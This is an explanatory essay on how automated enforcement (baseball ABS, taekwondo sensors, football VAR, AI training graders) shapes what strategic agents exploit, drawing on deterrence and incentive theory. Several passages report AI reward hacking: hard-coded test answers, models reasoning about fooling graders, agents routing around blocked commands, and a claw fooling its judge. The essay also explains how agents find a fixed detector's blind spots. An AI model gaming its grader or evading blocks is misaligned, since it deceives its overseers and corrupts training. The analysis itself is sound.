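# How automated enforcement changes what strategic agents learn to exploit

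## What changes when a machine takes over from a human judge?

Automated enforcement uses a detector, which is a device or program that decides, or helps to decide, whether someone has broken a rule or earned a point. Baseball leagues use tracking cameras, taekwondo tournaments use sensors in the fighters' padding, road regulators use electronic logs in truck cabs, and AI companies use programs that grade their models' output. A strategic agent is a person, team or trained program that adjusts its behaviour to do well under the enforcement it faces. Strategic agents look for an advantage under any judge, but detectors and human judges have different weaknesses.

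Replacing a human judge with a machine can remove one exploit and create another, as baseball and taekwondo show. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it crossed the strike zone, an invisible area over home plate. The catcher, who squats in front of the umpire, can make a strike call more likely on a borderline pitch by moving the glove slightly while catching it, a skill known as framing. Deshpande and Wyner (2017), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Pitch Framing*, estimated that umpires would call one such pitch a strike 54% of the time with a baseline catcher and 64% of the time with Buster Posey. A tracking camera measures the ball's path, so moving the glove does not affect the measurement. In taekwondo, sensors register any contact above a set force. Moenig (2017), in *Dominant features and negative trends in the current World Taekwondo Federation (WTF)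 competition system*, argues that fighters now score with light touches that human judges would probably have ignored.

### The three jobs of a judge

A judge notices an act, decides whether it falls under the rule, and imposes a consequence. A football referee sees a defender's leg meet an attacker's, decides that the contact was a foul, and awards a penalty kick. Engineers treat these steps as separate tasks, even though one person does them all in a second or two. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out, and proposes that designers could automate each of these to a different degree. Noticing roughly corresponds to acquiring information, deciding to analysing it and selecting a decision, and imposing a consequence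 to carrying the decision out.

Before a machine can take over from a human judge, somebody has to restate the rule in terms of things the machine can measure. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) traces how Major League Baseball (MLB) spent seven years doing this for the strike zone, a rule that looks very clear. The rulebook defines the zone as a three-dimensional box whose top and bottom depend on the batter's stance. Tracking the stance proved unreliable, partly because the system had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder, so the league settled on fixed percentages of the batter's standing height: 27% for the bottom and 53.5% for the top. It also replaced the box with a flat plane at the middle of the plate. A dropping curveball that clips the box is a strike under the rulebook, but umpires rarely call it one, and the league wanted the machine to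 match how umpires call pitches.

The machine enforces a strike zone that differs by design from the written one. Pitchers who learn to hit it are learning the measurable version of the rule, and an agent can exploit any difference between that version and the rule's purpose.

### Four ways to divide the work

South Korea's top baseball league, the KBO, has gone furthest, fully replacing the umpire's judgment of pitches. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes how, since the start of the 2024 season, a tracking system has measured every pitch and a second system has sent the call to the umpire's earpiece. The umpire passes on the call, and nobody can challenge it.

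MLB tested full replacement in lower leagues and dropped it. Wang and colleagues report a 2024 league survey in which only 8% of players and coaches wanted full replacement, 54% preferred a right of appeal, and 38% preferred umpires alone. The league therefore kept the human decision and added an appeal to the machine. Under the rules that MLB (2026) set out before the season, the umpire calls every pitch, and the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge the call at once by tapping the hat or helmet. The automated ball-strike system (ABS) then gives a binding ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) counted 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games up to August 24, a little over four a game, and ABS overturned the umpire in 53.6% of them. They also found that players let many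 wrong calls stand. Framing can still help on every call that nobody challenges, and players now have to learn when to appeal.

In football, the video assistant referee (VAR) is an official who watches replays in a separate room. The International Football Association Board (IFAB) writes the laws of the game, and its *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* requires the referee on the pitch to decide first, as if no VAR existed. The VAR checks the footage of every possible goal, penalty or straight red card but can only recommend a review. The referee makes the final decision and changes the original one only for a "clear and obvious error". Cameras help officials notice offences, but people still decide and punish. A player who can mislead the referee about how hard a tackle was may therefore still mislead the VAR, though the extra camera angles presumably make this harder.

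The automatic grader in AI training does all three jobs. A model writes a piece of code, a program runs it against a set of tests and scores the result, and training adjusts the model based on that score. No person reviews the individual decisions, so nobody can point out that a piece of code passed the tests but looked odd.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and blind spots

Two rates describe how accurately a judge or detector works. The catch rate is the share of actual violations that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of compliant acts that it wrongly flags. Trestcov (2022), in *Compliance Behavior under Surveillance*, gives figures for penalty decisions in Germany's top football division, the Bundesliga, in 2017/18, its first season with VAR. If the decision after review counts as the truth, the referees' first decisions sort like this:

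| | Referee first gave a penalty | Referee first gave none |
|---|---:|---:|
| Foul, according to the final decision | 68 | 25 |
| No foul, according to the final decision | 9 | not counted |

Without help, the referees caught 68 of 93 fouls, or 73%. (The real figure was lower if the reviewers missed fouls too.) We can't calculate the false alarm rate without the empty cell, the number of clean challenges in the penalty area that the referees rightly let go. If there had been 891 of those, the rate would have been 9 out of 900, or 1%. Of the 77 penalties that referees gave, 9 were wrong, or 12%. This share of wrong flags is different from the false alarm rate, and is usually much larger when violations are rare.

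Baseball provides both rates, because cameras measure every pitch and a strike call can count as the flag. In 2023, the KBO's last season with human calls, umpires flagged about 85% of the pitches inside the zone and 5% of those outside it. Cho and Lee, who reported these figures, judged the umpires against their own reconstruction of the zone the machine would use a year later, so some of the apparent errors are only differences between that zone and the one the umpires were calling.

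A detector's average catch rate may not show how easily a strategic agent can exploit it. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of violations. The first misses 10% at random. The second always misses one kind of violation, which makes up 10% of the total, and catches all the others. An agent facing the first detector can do little but gamble, while an agent who discovers the gap in the second can break the rule safely until the gap is closed. A kind of violation that a detector misses every time, or nearly every time, is called a blind spot.

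Some blind spots are deliberate. VAR does not review a yellow card that the referee failed to show. IFAB's *Law changes 26/27* extended its powers to red cards that follow from a clearly wrong second yellow, but not to a yellow card wrongly withheld. Human judges also have dependable weaknesses, and pitch framing exploits one of them. But umpires differ from one another and have good and bad days, while a sensor with a fixed threshold responds in much the same way to the same kick in every hall that uses it, so a trick that beats it once is worth practising.

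### How agents find out what works

Athletes learn what electronic scoring rewards by trying things, copying others and being coached. The Associated Press reported in *Is that a kick?* (2016) that taekwondo fighters at the 2016 Olympics were using kicks that no traditional school teaches, because the electronic scoring rewarded them. The South Korean gold medallist Oh Hye-Ri won mostly with old-fashioned head kicks but also practised the odd ones: "If it can win the fight, you have to try." Jean Lopez, who directed the US team, disliked teaching the odd kicks and thought they had compromised the sport.

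A sport's style can also change because coaches select different athletes, without any athlete learning new habits. If long legs help a fighter reach the sensors, coaches can pick fighters with long legs. The head coach of the German men's team told Moenig that reach had become a strong factor in choosing athletes. This is only one coach's account, and Moenig knew of no statistics relating height to success.

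AI models adapt mainly through training. In reinforcement learning, a model might write sixteen solutions to a programming task, and a grader gives each one a numerical score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make solutions that scored above the group's average slightly more likely and the rest slightly less likely. It repeats this for thousands of other tasks.

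The score is the only information about quality that the adjustment uses. The grader gives each output y a score R(y), while V(y) is what the output is really worth to the designers. Training raises the average of R, but it raises the average of V only to the extent that outputs with higher R also tend to have higher V. If one of the sixteen solutions has no working method and just returns the answers the tests look for, it gets the same R as a correct program, and training makes both more likely. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls such scores proxies, with passing tests as a proxy for working code and user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation.

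No simple program can check whether a reply is witty or kind, and people cannot read millions of replies. For qualities like these, developers build a reward model, which is trained to predict human or rule-based judgments and used to score another model's outputs. A reward model can learn accidental patterns along with the intended ones. Rogero recounts that OpenAI made one to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, and it gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures than to comparable outputs that did not. The models in training began to mention goblins, OpenAI used some of their outputs to train later models, and the pattern spread.

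The goblins were harmless, but they are a case of reward hacking, which means scoring highly, in training or testing, in a way the designers did not intend. Sometimes this can fairly be called cheating. Rogero cites recent models that reason in writing about how to fool the grader. Older and much simpler systems did it without any plan. One steered a boat in circles to collect bonus items and never finished the race. Another controlled a digital claw and learned to hover it in front of a ball, so that the human judge thought it had grasped the ball. This trick closely resembles framing.

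Unlike such systems, athletes know what the sport is supposed to be, and some act on that knowledge. Kim So-hui, another South Korean champion in 2016, told the Associated Press that she declined to use the new kicks. In basic reinforcement learning, such reluctance lasts only if it does not reduce reward too much.

### Four responses, and how to tell them apart

An agent may respond to a new detector by obeying the rule, which is called compliance. The sign of compliance is a drop in violations, counted independently of the detector, without an offsetting rise in other misconduct.

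Displacement occurs when agents shift from a monitored kind of misconduct to a kind, time or place that isn't monitored. The count of monitored misconduct falls, as it would if the agents had complied, so an observer has to check what the detector doesn't cover to tell the two apart. According to Rogero, when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that hosts code, AI agents tried other commands to get around the block. Someone who saw only a log of the blocked commands could have concluded that the agents had given up.

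An agent games the measure when it produces what the detector rewards without doing what the rule was meant to secure. This can happen without breaking any rule, so counting violations can miss it. A gap between the detector's score and a separate measure of the rule's purpose reveals the gaming. For example, code may pass the tests the model trained on but fail new ones, or a fighter may score more points while kicking with less force.

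Concealment removes the evidence of misconduct without changing the misconduct itself. In April 2026, IFAB (2026) approved an optional rule that lets competitions give a red card to players who cover their mouths when confronting opponents, a measure against hidden discriminatory abuse. Nobody can read a player's lips behind a hand, on the pitch or on a replay, so players are punished for the covering itself. To recognise concealment, an investigator needs other evidence, such as a witness who heard the words or, for an AI model, the finished code compared with the model's own account of how it wrote it.

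Recorded violations cannot distinguish between these responses because, leaving false alarms aside, their number equals the violations committed multiplied by the catch rate, and both are unknown. Suppose players commit 100 fouls in a season and officials catch 80% of them, so 80 are recorded. A year later, only 40 are recorded. The players may have cut their fouls to 50 while officials still caught 80%, or they may still commit 100, having learned to do it in ways that officials catch only 40% of the time. A rising count is also ambiguous, since a better detector catches more violations even if players don't change their behavior.

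A second count that does not pass through the same detector helps. Trestcov had one because football referees must rule before any video review, so an overturned call leaves two decisions on record, one made without video and one with it. The study also followed players from leagues with VAR into international matches that did not yet have it, where any change in their fouling could not be explained by video review in those matches.

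## When does better detection make breaking a rule a bad bargain?

A better detector deters agents only if it changes what they expect to gain from breaking the rule. The standard calculation comes from economics. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in another activity. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everybody else but differ in what they stand to gain or lose.

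### Becker's condition

Let c be the value of complying with the rule, u the value of a violation that goes undetected, and v the value of a violation that ends in a penalty. If the detector catches a share q of violations, breaking the rule is worth (1 − q)u + qv on average. That is more than c when

q < (u − c) / (u − v)

The top of the fraction is what an undetected violation gains over compliance. The bottom is what a violator loses by getting caught.

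Suppose compliance is worth 1, an undetected violation 2 and a caught violation −1. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) assigned the same values to truthful answers, undetected lies and detected lies in an experiment on language models. With these values, a violation is worth more than compliance on average only if the catch rate is below one third. A violation is worth 1.4 on average at a catch rate of 20%, which is more than compliance, but only 0.5 at 50%.

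The effect of a better detector therefore depends on where the catch rate starts. If the rate rises from 10% to 30%, a calculating agent still breaks the rule. At 40% the agent complies, so a further rise to 90% changes nothing. Real populations respond more smoothly because people differ in what they stand to lose. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows that checking everyone at the same rate deters only the people who would lose the most if caught.

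Harsher penalties also lower the catch rate needed to make breaking a rule a bad bargain. If a caught violation is worth −8 instead of −1, 10% is enough. Becker pointed out that if offenders cared only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those very severely. He also reported a common view among judges that the probability of punishment matters more than its severity. His model is consistent with that view only if offenders like taking risks.

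Even certain detection won't deter a violation if the penalty is no worse than the result of complying. A soccer defender who is otherwise certain to concede a goal may prefer to foul the attacker and face a penalty kick, because the kicker might miss.

The three values cover everything the agent cares about, including conscience. Kim So-hui, the taekwondo champion who declined to use the new kicks, presumably valued fighting in the traditional way more than her rivals did. This arguably makes the theory too flexible, because some choice of payoffs can explain almost any single act. The theory is easier to test when the catch rate changes and the payoffs stay roughly the same, as when a football league adds video review without changing the punishment for a foul.

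### False alarms make compliance less attractive

So far the detector has never flagged an innocent agent. Suppose that it flags a share f of compliant acts, and that a wrongly flagged agent also ends up with −1. Compliance is then worth (1 − f) − f, or 1 − 2f. A violation is still worth 2 − 3q, so it pays when

q < (1 + 2f) / 3

A false alarm rate of 10% raises the required catch rate from 33% to 40%, and a rate of 25% raises it to 50%. An enforcer can therefore catch more violations and deter fewer. Suppose a detector catches 35% of violations and never flags a compliant act. Its operator makes it more sensitive, so that it catches 45% but also flags 20% of compliant acts. The required catch rate is now about 47%, more than the detector achieves, so breaking the rule becomes the better choice.

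*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) traces the general result to a 1986 model by Png. If the guilty and the wrongly convicted lose the same amount, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point cancels the deterrent effect of raising the catch rate by one point. In the example above, it cancels only two thirds of a point, because a wrongly flagged agent loses 2 (from 1 to −1) while a caught violator loses 3 (from 2 to −1). For people who dislike risk, false alarms weaken deterrence more than missed violations do.

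Rizzolli and Stanca used two laboratory experiments to test how errors in punishment affect deterrence. Participants chose whether to steal from one another, knowing the chances that a thief would escape and that an innocent person would be punished. Both kinds of error weakened deterrence, and wrongful punishment weakened it more. The difference disappeared when the experimenters held the expected utility gain from stealing constant, so ordinary dislike of risk was enough to explain it, and a special aversion to injustice played no significant part.

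Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, challenges the traditional view that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence. According to Rizzolli and Stanca's summary, the argument concerns mistakes of identity, in which a crime did happen but the court convicts the wrong person. If people run that risk whether or not they commit crimes, it gives them no reason to commit one. The argument applies less to the detectors considered here. When a sensor in a taekwondo vest or a grader of computer code makes an error, it usually identifies the right agent but misjudges the act, and agents can change how they act.

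False alarms can also drive away people who had no intention of cheating. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, says enforcers have to weigh deterrence against the harm done when fear of mistaken sanctions discourages harmless behaviour. If staying away is worth 0, honest agents in the example leave once the false alarm rate passes 50%. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that more checking brings proportionally more false alarms, and find that accuracy peaks at the level of checking that just deters cheating. Any further checks fall on honest applicants, because there is nobody left to deter.

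### Why a 70% catch rate can deter less than a 50% one

Becker's condition uses a single catch rate, which is adequate for a detector that misses violations at random but not for one that consistently misses certain kinds.

Suppose a human judge catches every form of a violation half the time. Breaking the rule is then worth 0.5 on average, whichever form an agent chooses. Now suppose a machine replaces the judge, and the violation has ten variants. The machine always catches seven of them and never catches the other three. If agents pick variants at random, it catches 70% of violations. That looks like a clear improvement, and it is one against agents who know nothing about the machine.

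| | Catch rate across all ten variants | Value to an agent who picks at random | Value to an agent who knows the gaps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random judge | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repeatable machine | 70% | −0.1 | 2 |

An agent that follows the rule earns 1 in every case. No agent that understands the payoffs would break the rule under the random judge, but the informed agent breaks it every time under the machine and earns 2.

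The agent may have to find a gap by trial and error. If it tries one new variant at a time, it gets caught 1.75 times on average before finding a gap. (The three gaps divide the search order into four stretches, and each of the seven monitored variants is equally likely to fall in any of them, so on average a quarter of the seven come before the first gap.) Each time it is caught, the agent gets −1 instead of the 1 it would get by complying. That is a loss of 2, so it loses 3.5 on average during the search. Each undetected violation gains 1 over compliance, so after an average search the agent comes out ahead from the fourth one on. One in six agents gets caught at least four times before finding a gap.

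Rarer gaps take more attempts to find. With one gap among a hundred variants, an agent is caught an average of 49.5 times before finding it and loses 99 in total. That is hopeless for most athletes, but perhaps not for a program that produces thousands of outputs a day.

This calculation assumes that the machine's errors repeat. If the enforcer fixes an error before the agent has exploited it four times, an average search loses money. Random checks can also help the enforcer, because they leave no variant reliably safe. The calculation also assumes that the agent can tell which attempts the machine caught, and that the variants it misses are worth as much as the others. If a camera misses only fouls that are too gentle to stop an attacker, a defender gains nothing by learning them.

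It also assumes repeated play, though not necessarily by the same agent. A fighter with one Olympic bout has little time to experiment but can copy what worked for someone else, so the whole sport benefits when one athlete or coach does the experimenting.

Finally, experimenting is worthwhile only if the penalties are tolerable. Suppose an agent is banned for life the first time it is caught and earns nothing afterward. If it has T rounds left and tries one variant, it has a 30% chance of earning 2T and a 70% chance of ending with −1. That averages 0.6T − 0.7, which is always less than the T it would earn by complying. A ban on the second catch is a weaker deterrent because an agent caught once can go back to obeying. One experiment is then worth making if five or more rounds are left.

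Training an AI model with a fixed grader comes close to meeting all these conditions. The grader makes the same mistakes each time, the model makes many attempts, and the only penalty for a bad attempt is a low score. But unlike the imaginary agent, the model does not plan a search. Each penalised attempt makes similar attempts less likely, so if several early violations are caught, the model may learn to stop breaking the rule before it stumbles on a gap in the grader's detection.

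The contrast between the judge and the machine is deliberately simplified. Some human errors are also predictable, as pitch framing shows, and some automated systems behave erratically.

### Every available route has to cost more than compliance

When there are several ways to cheat, the threshold therefore applies to each one separately. In the running example, each variant must be caught at least one third of the time, and catching seven variants every time does not make up for never catching the other three.

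Ebrahimi and Franceschetti work through a case in which the routes also differ in cost. A loan applicant who falls short of the required score can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, fake an income figure at 0.3 or fake a statement of assets at 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so an applicant who is caught ends up 2 worse off than one who is accepted. If the lender detects each kind of fake 5% of the time, the expected penalty adds 0.1 to the cost of each. The applicant then fakes assets, which has the lowest total cost at 0.3. At 40% detection, faking income costs 1.1 and faking assets costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

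Suppose the lender concentrates on the more popular fake, checking assets at 40% but income still at 5%. Faking income costs 0.4, which is less than the credential costs, so the applicant switches from faking assets to faking income. Checking assets at just over 20% and income at just over 15% would have prevented both. Becker noted in passing that offenders substitute one offence for another, and this example shows how an enforcer can cause the substitution.

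Blocking every fake does not always lead applicants to improve honestly. If the real credential cost more than acceptance is worth, the deterred applicant would give up. An enforcer who sees cheating fall should therefore check whether the former cheats now comply or have left.

### Rewarding what the machine can measure

Agents can also respond to better detection without breaking any rule, by neglecting whatever the detector doesn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem for employers in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to neglect what the tests don't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

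In the model, an agent divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer cannot. Agents don't mind working up to a point, so they will put in some effort for a fixed wage and divide it as the employer asks. Suppose a builder is content to work eight hours a day, and the value of a house renovation is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on care. Under a fixed wage, the builder can spend four hours on each, for a value of 16. The owner then adds a bonus for finishing early, which only speed earns. If an hour of care is as tiring as an hour of speed, the builder may work ten hours instead of eight but will spend all of them on speed, so the value falls to zero.

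Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in such a case, where the unmeasured task is essential, the best payment of this kind has no bonus. Measuring completion time more accurately would not help the owner, because the owner still could not measure care. They suggest that this is why home remodelling contracts seldom include incentives for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts, whose buyers can specify and monitor quality, often do.

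The result depends on effort being a substitute, meaning that more work on one task makes work on the other more costly. In the teaching version of the model, the best bonus for the measured task rises and falls with

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the unmeasured task's marginal cost rises with effort on that task. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller, in extreme cases negative. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, C₁₂ is negative and a larger bonus is better, because more effort on the measured task also encourages effort on the unmeasured one.

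A penalty for failing at the measured task works the same way as a bonus for succeeding at it. So when a machine starts to strictly enforce one part of a job, the effect on the rest of the job depends on whether the two compete for effort.

### When agents improve and when they game

Computer scientists call a related problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who can change his features before the Jury sees them. Acceptance is worth +1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so he changes his features when doing so gets him accepted and costs less than 2.

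Their example is a school that finds that pupils from homes with many books do well, and starts to admit on that basis. Parents can then buy books that nobody will read. Suppose that the good pupils are those whose families start with more than 100 books, that each extra book costs 0.04, and that admission is worth 2 to a family, so a family will buy books to get in only if it needs fewer than 50. If the school sets the bar at 100, every family with between 50 and 100 books will buy enough to reach it. If the school raises the bar to 150, only families that started with more than 100 will find it worth reaching. Admissions are accurate again, but deserving pupils whose families have fewer than 150 books now have to buy useless ones to get a place.

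Hardt and colleagues prove that the Jury can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure like this. They tested the approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network, and it outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers did little gaming. With more general costs, getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless many other problems believed to be hard can also be solved quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a similar assumption, no fast method finds even a rule that is better than its close neighbours.

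Raising the required score cannot screen out cheats who already reach the maximum. A program that passes every test in a suite, for example, cannot pass any more. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that checking for fakes is most valuable when a measure is informative, easy to fake and capped. Keeping the rule secret is not a dependable alternative because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, rules leak, and outsiders can often infer them from who gets accepted.

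In the Jury's game, every change of features counts as gaming because the Jury wants to know what the Contestant was like at the start. But evaluators often want people to change. A school, for example, may want its entrance exam to make applicants study. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines when a scoring rule can induce such effort.

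They imagine a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to each score. An hour spent cheating adds 3 points to the test score only, and an hour spent copying answers adds 3 points to the homework score only. If only the test counts, the student gains more by cheating. If both count equally, an hour of study adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3, so the student studies, even though studying is the less efficient way to raise either score alone. With these returns, the student has no reason to cheat or copy as long as neither score makes up more than two thirds of the grade.

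Whether an evaluator can get the student to study depends on how long cheating and copying would take to match the effect of an hour of study. Here they take 2/3 of an hour each, or 80 minutes together, so the dishonest route is slower. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, they would take 2/5 of an hour each, or 48 minutes together. Then no weighting of the scores could make the student study, and neither could any more complicated rule that rewards higher scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any number of activities and measures, an evaluator can get agents to put all their effort into one activity exactly when no mix of other activities achieves at least the same scores with less effort.

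The model contains no detector, but if checks reduced the average return on an hour of cheating or copying from 5 points to 4, replacing an hour of studying would take a full hour of cheating and copying. A suitable weighting could then again make studying at least as attractive as the alternatives. An evaluator can therefore induce real work either by making cheating less productive or by adding a measure that real work improves and cheating does not.

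Both models assume that agents know how the scoring works. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes this assumption and also replaces the score with a pass-or-fail result, so agents put in enough effort to be reasonably sure of passing. Agents' beliefs also affect deterrence. A new detector may deter people at first because they overrate it, then deter them less once they learn what it misses.

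### What the theory predicts

If agents weigh their options roughly as these models assume, a new detector should reduce the kinds of violation it catches more than the kinds it misses. Total misconduct may hardly change. The average catch rate will be a poor guide to whether it changes, and the catch rate for the kind of violation agents are least likely to be caught committing should be a better guide.

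If a detector stays fixed, exploits should appear after a delay, once agents find them, and then spread as others copy them. They should appear sooner where a failed attempt has little consequence, as in training, than where it can mean losing a medal or a career. Frequent false alarms will probably weaken compliance or drive honest agents away.

Agents should really improve most often when they are able to do the honest work and it raises several measured scores at once. When a detector rewards one narrow quantity, and raising it takes effort away from everything else, that quantity should rise while unmeasured qualities decline.

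An agent who only compares payoffs should go back to breaking the rule as soon as the detector is gone. A football player used to video review, for example, should foul more in a match without it. If he still plays as cleanly there, that would count against the whole approach, because habit or training would explain some of the behavior that the theory attributes to calculation.

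## Did video review make footballers commit fewer fouls?

Video review probably made footballers foul less, but the size of the effect is hard to measure. Most studies count the fouls referees gave, and video review can change that number without changing how players behave.

The most detailed evidence comes from Germany, where the Bundesliga introduced the video assistant referee (VAR) two years before the second division, so Trestcov could compare the two divisions. On average, players accustomed to VAR also fouled less in European matches that did not yet have it, which is not what the payoff theory predicts.

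People still make the decisions under VAR, so it is a test of better detection more than of automation. *Psychology at the screen*, a study of 1,520 English Premier League matches between 2021 and 2025, counted 250 times when the VAR sent the referee to the pitchside monitor. The referee changed the decision in 233 of those cases. The reviewers also make mistakes. *Football referees issue more yellow cards following VAR interventions* (Samuel, Galily and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that 6 of 48 interventions in the first part of the 2022/23 Premier League season were wrong.

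### What VAR may review

VAR covers goals, penalties, straight red cards and cases in which the referee cards the wrong player. It does not cover ordinary fouls in midfield or first yellow cards. From July 2026, IFAB also lets VAR correct a card shown to the wrong team, and competitions may let it correct a clearly mistaken corner kick decision. According to Football365's *More VAR, fewer tactical timeouts and advert breaks among law changes*, VAR can now also step in when an attacker fouls a defender just before a corner or free kick is taken. Such fouls used to go unpunished because the ball was not yet in play.

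Video review corrects few decisions. *Implementation of the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) as a Career Change-Event* summarises an analysis of 804 matches from the early trials, which found about one clear error every three matches. VAR raised the accuracy of the decisions it covers from 93% to 98.9%. The 93% is high partly because most of these decisions are easy, but Bundesliga referees caught only 73% of actual penalty fouls.

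A player who responds only to VAR should therefore take more care to avoid violent tackles and fouls in his own penalty area. He has no new reason to avoid pulling a shirt near the halfway line.

### The German comparison

Trestcov used match records from three seasons, 2015/16 to 2017/18, with about 25,000 player appearances in each division. Using a method called difference-in-differences, Trestcov took the change in fouling in the Bundesliga after VAR arrived and subtracted the change in the second division over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both divisions equally, such as a new instruction to all German referees. Trestcov also adjusted for each player's usual level of fouling, the opposing team and the referee. The gap between the divisions stayed roughly constant before VAR, as the method requires.

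Trestcov used the referees' first decisions to separate two opposite effects. Video review can increase recorded violations because officials notice more of them (the monitoring effect), and it can reduce violations because players expect to be caught (the deterrence effect).

The monitoring effect for penalties was 37%, since VAR added 25 to the 68 that referees had correctly given. For what Trestcov calls severe fouls, the effect was 13%, since referees first gave 42, VAR cancelled 4 of those, and VAR added 5 to the remaining 38.

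To measure deterrence, Trestcov looked only at referees' first decisions. If referees judge as they did before video review, fewer first calls mean fewer fouls. Penalty fouls did not change during the first 12 or so matches and then fell by 32%. Severe fouls fell by 28% immediately. Trestcov suggests that players saw at once that a camera would catch violent conduct, whereas a soft hold in the penalty area may go unnoticed even on replay. Avoiding a violent tackle may also be easier than staying disciplined when an attacker is about to score.

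These percentages are less reliable than they appear. Trestcov does not show how the 32% fall in penalties follows from the main estimate, a fall of 0.031 against a Bundesliga average of 0.30, or about 10%. A separate estimate, made in four-week steps through the season, gives an average fall of 0.070, or 23%. The second division had no penalty records for individual players, so Trestcov assigned each team's penalties to all its players. The thousands of observations therefore contain far fewer independent events. Trestcov also seems to have chosen the 12-match threshold after seeing when the fall began in the same data.

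The two figures for severe fouls describe different offences. The 28% fall covers fouls that earned a yellow or a red card. The Bundesliga has more than a thousand yellow cards a season, so the 42 fouls behind the 13% rise in detection must be red-card fouls only. Most of the fall is therefore in yellow cards, which VAR could not add. The rise in detection can't be the direct cause of the whole fall, though players who were worried about red cards may have tackled more carefully in general.

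### Did punished players learn more?

Trestcov also reports that players became more careful after VAR had punished them personally, beyond the general effect. Players committed 0.11 to 0.13 fewer severe fouls per match after VAR had given them a red card, and 0.052 fewer penalty fouls after VAR had caught them giving away a penalty. Seeing VAR punish somebody else made less difference. Players who had witnessed a VAR penalty decision committed fewer penalty fouls by one estimate and almost the same number by another.

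These results are based on only 25 added penalties and 5 added red cards, and the fall in penalties is suspiciously large. The average Bundesliga player gives away about 0.011 penalties per match (93 penalties in roughly 8,300 appearances). The reported fall is nearly five times that rate, which is possible only if the punished players started far above the average. They did start above it, because each player's record before the punishment includes the foul that VAR caught. A player who gives away one penalty in 20 matches through bad luck, and none in the next 20, shows a fall of 0.05 per match without having learned anything. Some of the players may well have learned a lesson, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the fall was due to learning rather than luck.

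### Perhaps the referees changed

The estimate of deterrence depends on referees making their first calls as they did before VAR. The rules require this, but a referee who knows a colleague is watching replays may leave a close call to video review.

Suppose players commit 100 penalty fouls a season both before and after VAR arrives. Referees catch 80 of them before VAR, but afterwards they hesitate over close calls and give only 73. First calls have fallen by 9%, although no player has changed his behaviour. The hesitation also makes VAR look more useful. If VAR catches every foul the referees miss, it adds 27 to their 73, a monitoring effect of 37%. Had the referees still given 80, it would have added only 20, an effect of 25%. So hesitant referees could inflate both of Trestcov's main figures.

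The bias could also run the other way. *The Impact of VAR on Refereeing Behaviour in Football* (Simão, 2024), a master's thesis on English football, suggests that referees may award penalties more confidently when they know a review can correct them. Initial penalty calls would then rise, hiding some of the deterrent effect.

Trestcov checked the assumption with 468 observations from the second division in 2017/18, comparing the number of fouls called by referees who had already worked with VAR in the Bundesliga and by those who had not. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test had little chance of detecting one. For penalties, the standard error, a measure of how far chance could move the estimate, was 0.177, nearly six times the 0.031 fall that the study attributes to deterrence. For severe fouls, the margin of error was wide enough to include the entire effect. These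 matches also had no VAR, so the check did not test how referees behave when it is available.

Final decisions provide a somewhat better check. Penalties in these decisions rose when VAR arrived, then fell among players with at least 12 matches of experience with it. That later fall would be hard to explain if referees had merely become hesitant, because VAR should have restored many of the penalties they failed to give. It would not have restored all of them, because it corrects only clear errors.

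Other evidence also indicates that VAR affects how referees judge. Samuel, Galily and colleagues found that referees show more yellow cards after a VAR intervention, and suggest that a referee may be trying to regain control of the match. This finding concerns the minutes after a review, so it does not establish that referees' first penalty calls changed, but it is a reason to doubt that they judge exactly as before.

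### In matches without VAR

The European matches largely avoid this problem. The Champions League and the Europa League had no VAR during the period Trestcov studied, so referees couldn't leave decisions to video review. The same referees also judged players from countries with VAR and from countries without it.

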